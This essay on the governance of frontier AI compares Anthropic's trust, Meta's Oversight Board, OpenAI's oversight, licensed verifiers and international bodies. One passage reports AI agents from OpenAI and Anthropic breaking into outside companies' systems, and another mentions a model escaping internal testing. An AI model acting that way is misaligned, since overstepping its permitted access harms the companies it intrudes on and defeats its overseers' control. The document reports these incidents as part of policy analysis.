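Majone's argument about credible promises applies to companies as well as governments. A developer may sincerely promise to withhold a dangerous model, then find that keeping the promise would cost billions when a rival is about to launch. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to weaken its commitment to hold back models because nobody outside the company could enforce it. When the company listed its shares in November, Amodei said that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He can keep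 that promise only while he is in charge, whereas an independent body is supposed to hold his successors to it too.

An independent trust or oversight board gets its authority from the company's consent. The company's owners agree to the restraint, and later investors buy shares knowing the terms. That consent is a good reason for the company to obey but a poor reason to let the body decide what risks everyone else must bear, which is why critics call trustees unelected guardians. Yoshino and Lemos partly answer this objection by proposing that overseers from many regions and cultures judge the company against standards it can't change for its own convenience. These could be the company's earlier commitments or, as at Meta's Oversight Board, international human rights law. Overseers can then claim to enforce rules that others have already accepted rather than their own preferences.

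### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help its directors balance profit against the company's public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees insulated from any financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's trust elects directors but does not approve models. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under the company's IPO registration statement, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. According to NDTV Profit, they also can't dismiss the chief executive.

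Trustees who wanted to stop a release would first have to learn about it in time. They could then advise the board to intervene. If the board refused, they could remove the directors they had elected and choose new ones. But directors owe their duties to the company, so the new directors would have to reach their own view before telling management to hold the model back. That could take weeks, while management can release a model in a day. The board's safety and risk committee may offer a faster route. A Reuters report carried by KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both.

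Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides votes and profits among five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
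| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Two of those three are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who also chairs the board. Since the single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined, the founders can fill these seats without anyone else's support. Financial Express reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, so the public would gain real influence only in that case.

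These terms have applied since the shares began trading on 19 November. Public shareholders cannot outvote either the trust or the founders (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

One of the trust's four board seats is less secure than the others. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it "trickier". Some reports say the trust elects three directors, other shareholders elect three, and the seventh needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. A Nasdaq rule would normally keep company executives off it, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. If those reports are right, the trust needs the committee's consent to fill the seat that gives it a majority.

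The trust has already lost its majority once. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the majority to April 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. This left the trust with three of the six sitting directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Yoshino and Lemos credited the trust with a majority in July, but by this count it then held only half of the occupied seats.

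### Who the trustees are

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of an earlier appointment. In October 2026, the trust had four members and one vacancy (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

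The current trustees are distinguished people, but none of them made a career in AI safety, which the registration statement lists first among the trust's intended fields of expertise. The original trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, who left the following year for a government post. thezvi thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That may be enough for choosing directors. If the trustees had to judge a disputed safety test, they would need technical advice, and most of the people who know the model well work for Anthropic.

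The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he had been lenient with the company. But trustees who know that Anthropic might offer them a senior job have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they own no shares.

### Who can overrule or sue the trustees

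In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos criticized the trust because its governing agreement was secret, its trustees served only one-year terms, and shareholders could override it through poorly understood powers. The later filings affect each criticism differently.

The trust's rules remained secret until at least late October, when a Wall Street Journal report, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described them as undisclosed. Four days later, the registration statement described the trust's main powers, and Anthropic is legally liable if that statement misleads investors. The agreement itself would still be more useful to outsiders than a description of the powers. Loops had also asked Anthropic to publish a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trust can choose as a director.

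In October, Anthropic still publicly described the trust as having one-year terms. Trustees can serve again, but their reappointment each year depends on fellow trustees, who choose in consultation with the company.

The power to override the trust has changed most. Fortune (2026) reported that before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. Loops found no such power in the company's charter, which required the trust's consent to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock. Loops inferred that the power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. According to thezvi's reading of the registration statement, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

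This protects the trustees from outside investors who want faster growth. It also gives a veto over the trust to the people the trust is meant to oversee, since the founders include the chief executive and the president. Employees might use their votes to defend a safety commitment that the trustees had neglected, or to support a popular chief executive whom the trustees wanted to restrain. Employees' votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more weight to those who stand to gain less personally from a higher share price.

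The founders' voting power begins to lapse once two or fewer founders or successors remain. The employees' special shares expire with it, so this way of overruling the trust presumably ends too. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder. If the trust's share passed to someone else, the directors would still have to respect the company's public purpose.

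Few people can take the trustees to court. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, three lawyers who described the arrangement in 2023, wrote that Anthropic could enforce the trust, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but that members of the public, for whose benefit it exists, could not. Delaware law sets similar limits on who can sue the company's directors. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People who own no shares can't sue on these grounds, even if the company's conduct harms them.

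The trustees give the public some account of their work in a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can question and judge the trustees, which the commentary does not provide.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest-running comparable body. It decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in 2019 after several scandals over its handling of content, and the board issued its first decisions in January 2021.

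The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board and added $150 million in 2022, so it can't take this money back after an unwelcome ruling. The company chose the first four co-chairs, then chose other members with them. The board now selects new members itself, though the trustees who manage its money formally appoint them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases.

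Meta must follow the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must also reply publicly to the board's wider policy recommendations, but it can reject them. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

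The board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos. By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a better record than many sceptics expected, though the percentage weights minor wording changes and major reforms equally. The board also decides only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. In its first fifteen months, users submitted more than a million appeals and the board decided 20 cases.

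Kate Klonick, an American law professor, followed the Facebook team that designed the company's Oversight Board and published her findings in the Yale Law Journal in 2020. She thought the board could set a precedent for giving users a part in how platforms govern them, but that this would depend on how independent it was, including in its finances and its choice of cases. Facebook wrote the rules on both, and at first it let users appeal only when it had removed a post, not when it had left a harmful one up.

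Evelyn Douek, another law professor, expected the board to be more useful as a place for public argument than as a court. In *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* (2019), she suggested that it could expose blind spots in how the company made its rules, and that people in a divided society might accept rules they disliked if an independent body explained them. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticised the habit of judging content moderation one post at a time. Most of the important choices come earlier, when a company designs its automated filters or decides how many moderators to hire for each language, and appeals about single posts rarely address them.

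The board's most famous case supports both of Douek's arguments. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and asked the board to review its decision. In May the board upheld the suspension, but found that Facebook's rules did not allow for indefinite suspensions and gave the company six months to decide on a proper penalty. Facebook had to explain itself in response to the board's published reasoning, and it chose a two-year suspension. But it had declined to answer several of the board's questions, including some about how its service's design might have contributed to the violence.

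In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board could do little to stop these changes, because its binding authority covers only individual posts. In April it criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing no evidence that the company had first considered the effect on human rights, but the changes stayed in force.

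Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that AI raises different technical questions, but argue that the problem of restraining private power is the same. The stakes for the company differ, though. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring or removing a post, and it can reverse a mistake in minutes. A developer that obeyed an order to withhold its best model might lose billions, and if it released the model's weights for anyone to download, no later ruling could undo the release. Meta's obedience in small matters is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would react to a very expensive order. The board's practice of publishing its reasoning is easier to copy. A similar body for AI could publish its reasons for each release it reviewed, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and outsiders could compare its decisions over time.

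### The removal and return of Sam Altman

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI as a reason not to assume that power in an AI company is really distributed as it is on paper. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. Four years later it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors, but the charity's board kept control and had a duty to its mission, not to the investors. In November 2023 the board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it could legally dismiss without anyone else's approval.

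On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board and gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision just before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chairman, resigned the same day.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Only one of the directors who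 had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they lacked de facto authority because the staff refused to accept the decision. The board couldn't make engineers work for his successor or stop Microsoft from hiring them.

The directors' silence about why they had dismissed Altman made matters worse. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI, which published only a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that they had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal, and that the board had acted without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, did not give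 her reasons publicly until May 2024, six months after Altman's return. She said that he had repeatedly withheld information, and that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

It is hard to know whether a detailed explanation on the first day would have saved OpenAI's board. Some employees might have hesitated if they had seen evidence that their chief executive misled the board, but others would still have had shares to sell and a job offer from Microsoft. An overseer in this position needs support from employees, investors or a public authority before a crisis, because it can hardly build that support over a weekend. Anthropic's share structure now gives its employees a formal role in any similar conflict. Its trustees would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors were if the staff agreed with them, but the founders could overrule them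 if the staff did not.

### Who oversees OpenAI now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of OpenAI Group, a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.

Before it could reorganise, OpenAI had to satisfy two elected officials: the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operates. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and these two had been investigating whether the reorganisation would betray the charity's purpose. They agreed not to oppose it in return for certain conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of important changes to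 its governance.

The conditions strengthen the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, not the company. The committee can require OpenAI to take measures against a risk, including halting a model's release. Anthropic's trustees have no such binding authority over deployment. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

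The committee's independence depends heavily on this rule about the chair. Members of the Foundation's board had the power to overrule the company's directors, but when the reorganisation took effect, all of them except Kolter were also directors of the company, including Altman. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who did not sit on the company's board.

The conditions also make OpenAI's private overseers accountable to public officials in a way that Anthropic's trustees are not. If the Foundation stopped supervising the company, an attorney general could demand an explanation and go to court, and voters in Delaware or California could replace an attorney general who failed to act. Anthropic was never a charity, so no state official has had the same power over it. But neither attorney general has to review each release, and the conditions described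 here do not require the committee to tell the public why it approved or blocked one, so a wrongful approval could go unnoticed until it caused harm.

OpenAI may also try to renegotiate. One critic told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for the company to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

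## The case for expert panels and licensed auditors

The overseers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each watch one company and get most of their information from it. Other reformers would have the public, through its government, set how much risk is acceptable, and have outside specialists determine whether a model stays within that limit. Supporters say this gives technical findings official weight without putting experts in charge. In the same way, officials can close a well because of a laboratory's lead measurements, but the laboratory doesn't decide how much lead the law allows.

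The incidents of July 2026 gave these reformers a vivid example. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is truer of Anthropic's breaches, which nobody noticed at the time, than of OpenAI's, which Hugging Face's security team spotted. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed much of the theory behind them.

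### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield developed the theory with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated under it. They first set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a fuller version, starts from two problems. The first, which the paper calls a technical deficit, is that legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements. Governments often get round this by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, but this creates the second problem, a democratic deficit, because private actors then decide how much danger to accept in exchange for innovation.

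Hadfield and Clark would make companies buy regulation from private firms that the government has licensed. Suppose the aim is to stop terrorists from using frontier models to make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. It would also set the outcome the testing company must secure, which in their example is high confidence that even the best available attacks on a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins.

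Testing companies, each with its own methods, would then apply for licences, and the government would approve those it judged good enough. A developer would choose one of the licensed companies and pay for its services. The company could impose requirements on the developer and, if the government authorised it, collect fines. The government would check the company's results and could suspend, restrict or revoke its licence if dangerous models were getting through.

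Licensed private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on strictness, because each must achieve the same public outcome to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw engineers and investors into developing safety tests, which they think governments are badly placed to do themselves. Oversight might also become easier, since officials could watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

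A private regulator's democratic mandate comes from its government licence and the outcome that licence requires. This works best when the outcome can be counted. In Hadfield and Clark's example of self-driving cars, a government could compare the accident rates of companies under different regulators and see which regulator was failing. There is no comparable record of biological attacks that used a frontier model, and nobody wants to wait for attacks to create one. Hadfield and Clark therefore have a group of experts judge the testing companies' methods, at least at first. The government would license these companies based on expert opinion about their tests, with much less evidence about results.

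Frontier AI also has few developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that a market of competing regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. The FRONTIER Act would require assessment by licensed verifiers only for developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Few companies are that large. A verifier with two such clients could lose half its income by offending one of them.

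### Fathom's verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Fathom calls its version of the private regulator an independent verification organisation, which government licenses to certify that a developer meets publicly set safety outcomes. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate entities. Verifiers must examine the models with their own tools, because checking a company's paperwork would show only that it had followed its own procedures.

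Under Fathom's original scheme, developers would take part voluntarily, in return for a trusted certificate and more certainty about their legal liability. Virginia ordered a formal study in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a similar pilot in May. Fathom now thinks participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It also accepts that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part. This is a substantial concession, because competition was the reason for having a market.

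The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt to write licensed auditors and expert panels into federal law. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get developers to correct faults. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary could also form expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences, but the panels would have no binding authority.

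The bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence on several grounds, including that models the verifier had approved failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to document problems in writing. The listed grounds do not include being too strict, so the bill treats a verifier more harshly for wrongly approving a model than for giving advice that leads to a model being wrongly blocked.

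Under the June 2026 draft from which the bill grew, a verifier that found a problem would have alerted federal and state attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. Fathom liked this because it provided a way to stop a dangerous deployment without giving the government its own veto. Fathom contrasts the draft with Anthropic's framework, which would let the government block a model, and with OpenAI's blueprint, which would give the government only an advisory role. OpenAI also proposes that developers hire their own auditors, with a federal agency setting the audit method but not the level of safety a model must reach.

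### Ball's voluntary version

The policy analyst Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed attracting developers with legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a developer certified by a licensed private body should be immune from tort claims, meaning lawsuits for damages, over what its users do. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable for its own use of its models, for example if one escaped during internal testing and caused harm.

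The private body would publish safety standards, audit each developer once a year and withdraw protection from any that failed to comply. A government commission would license the private bodies. Some of its members, such as the director of the federal standards institute, would sit by virtue of their office, and Congress and the president would appoint the rest. If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection at once. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. Its purpose is to make a careful company avoid a lax certifier, because a disaster at another of the certifier's clients could expose the company to lawsuits too.

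| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | Yes, if they are very large |
| Who sets the standard? | Government sets the outcome, and the private regulator chooses the method | The private body | Congress sets a general test, and each verifier proposes how to apply it |
| What can the private body do to a developer? | Impose requirements and collect fines, with government authorisation | Withdraw its protection from lawsuits | Prescribe corrections and report danger to the government |
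| What can government do to the private body? | Suspend, restrict or revoke its licence | Revoke its licence, which removes all its clients' protection | Revoke its licence |

A developer that lost its certificate under Ball's scheme could still release its model and risk being held liable in court. His private bodies would therefore have less power than an agency with a veto, but they would also work under looser public instructions. The commission would mainly judge whether applicants were technically capable, and Ball does not want it to have broad power to make rules. He suggests that lawmakers could set targets, such as a number of injuries, once more data about real harms became available. Until then, the private bodies would largely decide how careful a developer has to be.

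Developers consent to this arrangement by joining it, but the fraudster's victims would lose their right to sue without their consent. A legislature can properly make that trade for them by statute, but it would be giving up their claims in exchange for standards it had not written and, in most cases, had not seen.

### Do the facts and the values separate?

Freedman argued that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. In a 2026 reply, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl calls the idea "catastrophically flawed". He writes that vaccines are safe, but the facts have not protected them from politics.

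The vaccine example shows that people may reject a sound finding. Freedman could accept that and still want the finding to come from someone with no stake in the answer. Scholl's objection is stronger when the politicians who dislike a finding also control the licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. A verifier that embarrassed the administration could reasonably worry about its next review.

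Even without political pressure, it is hard to separate factual questions from value judgments. Imagine that a panel of biologists and security researchers makes 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and that the safeguards fail in 20 of them. The failure rate is 2% regardless of who wins an election, but whether that is tolerable depends on how many people will try, what they could do with the answers and what would be lost by making the model more cautious. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Stricter safeguards might reduce that chance while refusing many more legitimate questions from vaccine researchers. The panel can't use biology to determine how many of those refusals a given reduction in risk would justify.

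Hadfield, Clark and Freedman agree that the panel should report the 2% and the government should decide whether it is low enough. But the 2% already depends on the panel's choices. The panel decided how skilled its attackers would be and how long they would persist, and when the answers were graded, someone must have decided whether a vague but encouraging reply counted as a failure. The 2% is also subject to chance. After 20 failures in 1,000 attempts, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from just over 1% to just over 3%. If the legal limit were 3%, the model would pass if the panel had to prove it dangerous, but fail if the developer had to prove it safe.

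Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of choice since 1953, when Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more proof that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Freedman has roughly this role in mind for verifiers.

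Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists make such judgments much earlier, while they are still collecting the evidence. Her example was research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examining the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours. Whoever classifies a borderline slide has to lean towards either false alarms or missed dangers. A verifier grading a model's borderline answers faces much the same choice, and a probability calculated from the grades will reflect that leaning.

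Hadfield and Clark report that a technical committee in China turned the country's rules on generative AI into tests with numerical limits. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. A model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. These limits on forbidden answers and excessive caution are political decisions in the form of a technical standard, though developers can at least read them.

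Hadfield and Clark's own example is less explicit. Their expert group would decide, case by case, what counts as "high confidence" or "not vulnerable", and those definitions largely determine how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to add more precise requirements over time. Until it does, critics could fairly call the group a small guardianship, since it would choose the acceptable level of risk as well as measure the risk.

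The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since it requires verifiers to weigh benefits against risks, which they can't do without a view on how much the benefits are worth. Because each applicant proposes its own measures, two verifiers might disagree about which risks are acceptable and both get licences. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a day of role-play in which participants tried out the process on two cases, a model that writes insecure code and one that encourages self-harm. Philosophers, political scientists and tort lawyers took part alongside machine-learning specialists. Including people from other fields was sensible, but it suggests that verification involves more than measurement.

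Government could make more of these decisions itself than the proposals require. It could publish the failure rate it will accept, the kind of attacker it has in mind and who gets the benefit of the doubt, and leave verifiers to design and run the tests. The numbers would need frequent revision, and Hadfield and Clark looked for an alternative to ordinary regulation because it is slow. An agency could revise them faster than a legislature if the statute required it. Verifiers would still have to judge borderline answers, so they should have to record those judgments where someone else can check them.

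### Who pays the verifier?

Scholl's main objection is that a verifier asking only for the government's minimum will attract clients by being quick and cheap, while one that asks for more will lose them. He compares this situation with that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which banks paid and could replace if a rating was too low. Some buyers of AI may not object to a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

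He also notes that Hadfield and Clark's private regulator can penalize a developer and still keep it as a client, whereas the only meaningful penalty available to Fathom's verifier would end its contract with the developer and the income from it. The verifier might therefore let a small breach go unpunished.

Reformers considered assigning rating agencies to clients at random. Scholl thinks random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. It would certainly weaken the incentive to be fast and cheap. But the government could still remove the worst performers from the pool, so verifiers would compete for the approval of the public authority whose standard they enforce. Fathom sees Anthropic's framework as pointing in a similar direction, since it calls for pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.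 These ideas limit the market to protect verifiers' independence, which seems reasonable where a wrongful approval could kill thousands of people.

Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators may help their clients cheat, and that governments may not spend enough on supervising these regulators. They hope that rival regulators will expose one another's lapses, but they say the model can't make up for a government unwilling to regulate. Revoking the licence of a firm that verifies half the industry takes determination, and in Ball's scheme it would expose all the firm's clients to lawsuits at once.

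Staffing raises another conflict of interest. Freedman and Hadfield say that groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, already have much of the necessary expertise. Ball expects at least some of a verifier's staff to come from AI companies, possibly with a financial stake in their former employers. He suggests making them sell those stakes, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. These rules would remove the most obvious conflicts, but a tester could still hope for a job at the company whose model they are testing.

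### Panels and auditors in law and in promises

The European Union has given an expert panel a formal role but no binding authority. Under the AI Act, the Commission appoints a scientific panel of up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers, take no instructions and publicly declare their interests. National governments can also ask the experts for help and may have to pay for it.

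If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't oblige it to. The panel can't demand documents from the developer itself and has to ask the Commission to do so. This clearly separates experts from officials and leaves the Commission answerable for the result. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish an alert, so if officials ignored one and the model later caused harm, the public might not learn that the panel had warned of it.

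California passed two laws on outside assessment of AI on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how third-party verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Companies could already commission outside tests, but the state now has a say in what makes a tester credible.

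SB 813 became law in a different form from the one its supporters first proposed. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which describes the January version, names Fathom as the bill's source and says the state would create a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The commission was still in the bill's title when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a June version. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the enacted law's heading as "Independent verification organizations", with no mention of the commission. Fathom's part in the bill matters when judging its claims about how widely the idea has spread. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from AI companies, so it has no obvious financial interest in sparing them.

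Illinois has gone further than a registry by requiring yearly audits under SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit of large developers, separate from the work of licensed verifiers, to check whether each company had complied with its own published safety framework. The developer would choose and could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. Such an audit can show that a company followed its framework, but not that the framework was strict enough, because the company wrote it.

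In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Amodei wants these teams to have "employee-like access" so that they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, according to Rubio-Licht. An evaluator who can read internal messages and talk to engineers should notice things that an annual visitor would miss. But the arrangement rests on the company's own pledge, so unless a contract or law prevents it, the company can select the evaluators, decide what they may publish and end their access. Miranda Bogen, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, also wants evaluators to be able to tell people outside the company when a model fails a safety check. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds a serious fault might be able to report it only to the managers who had decided to accept it.

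The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, also relies on the companies' cooperation. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so no court can make a company act on its auditor's findings. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The president can dismiss Clayton, which gives voters someone to hold responsible. But no statute sets the level of risk he should accept under the accord,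 a task that Hadfield and Clark reserved for government.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American brokerage firms fund and that can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the authority's rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) summarises Google's own proposal from a few weeks earlier, for an "industry-backed" organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, objects that a body like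 the one Hassabis wants would give companies too much influence over its money and its management. She argues that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. If the federal overseer could rewrite the body's safety standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can rewrite the brokers' rules, the government would keep the final say on risk, within whatever limits the Constitution places on private regulators. The companies would be setting their own standard if the overseer could only check that the audits had taken place.

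## The case for international bodies, and the dispute over national jurisdiction

If the US government decides how much risk American developers may take, it also decides for billions of people who cannot vote in American elections. Someone in Nairobi could die in an epidemic that began with a model American officials had approved. A hospital in Munich could lose a tool because the same officials withdrew it, as users abroad lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Supporters of international bodies conclude that no single country's voters can authorise such decisions, even if that country's regulator is careful and its courts are fair.

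Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe how easily AI risks cross borders. People in almost any country can use a model online, and a thief could copy one. Someone could use a model to design a biological agent in one country and release it in another. If each country regulates alone, some will regulate too little, and competition may push the others to take more risks. They add that some people lack meaningful representation, even though everyone has a stake in the outcome.

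*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), by the international lawyer Simon Chesterman, cites a United Nations advisory body's review of the most prominent international AI initiatives. The seven members of the G7, a group of wealthy industrialised countries, belonged to all of them, and more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Chesterman also notes that many people in developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. A body that represented them would have to take wrongly blocking a deployment as seriously as wrongly approving one.

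### Who should have a say in a release

A maxim of Roman private law held that "what touches all must be approved by all". Political theorists now call this the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it.

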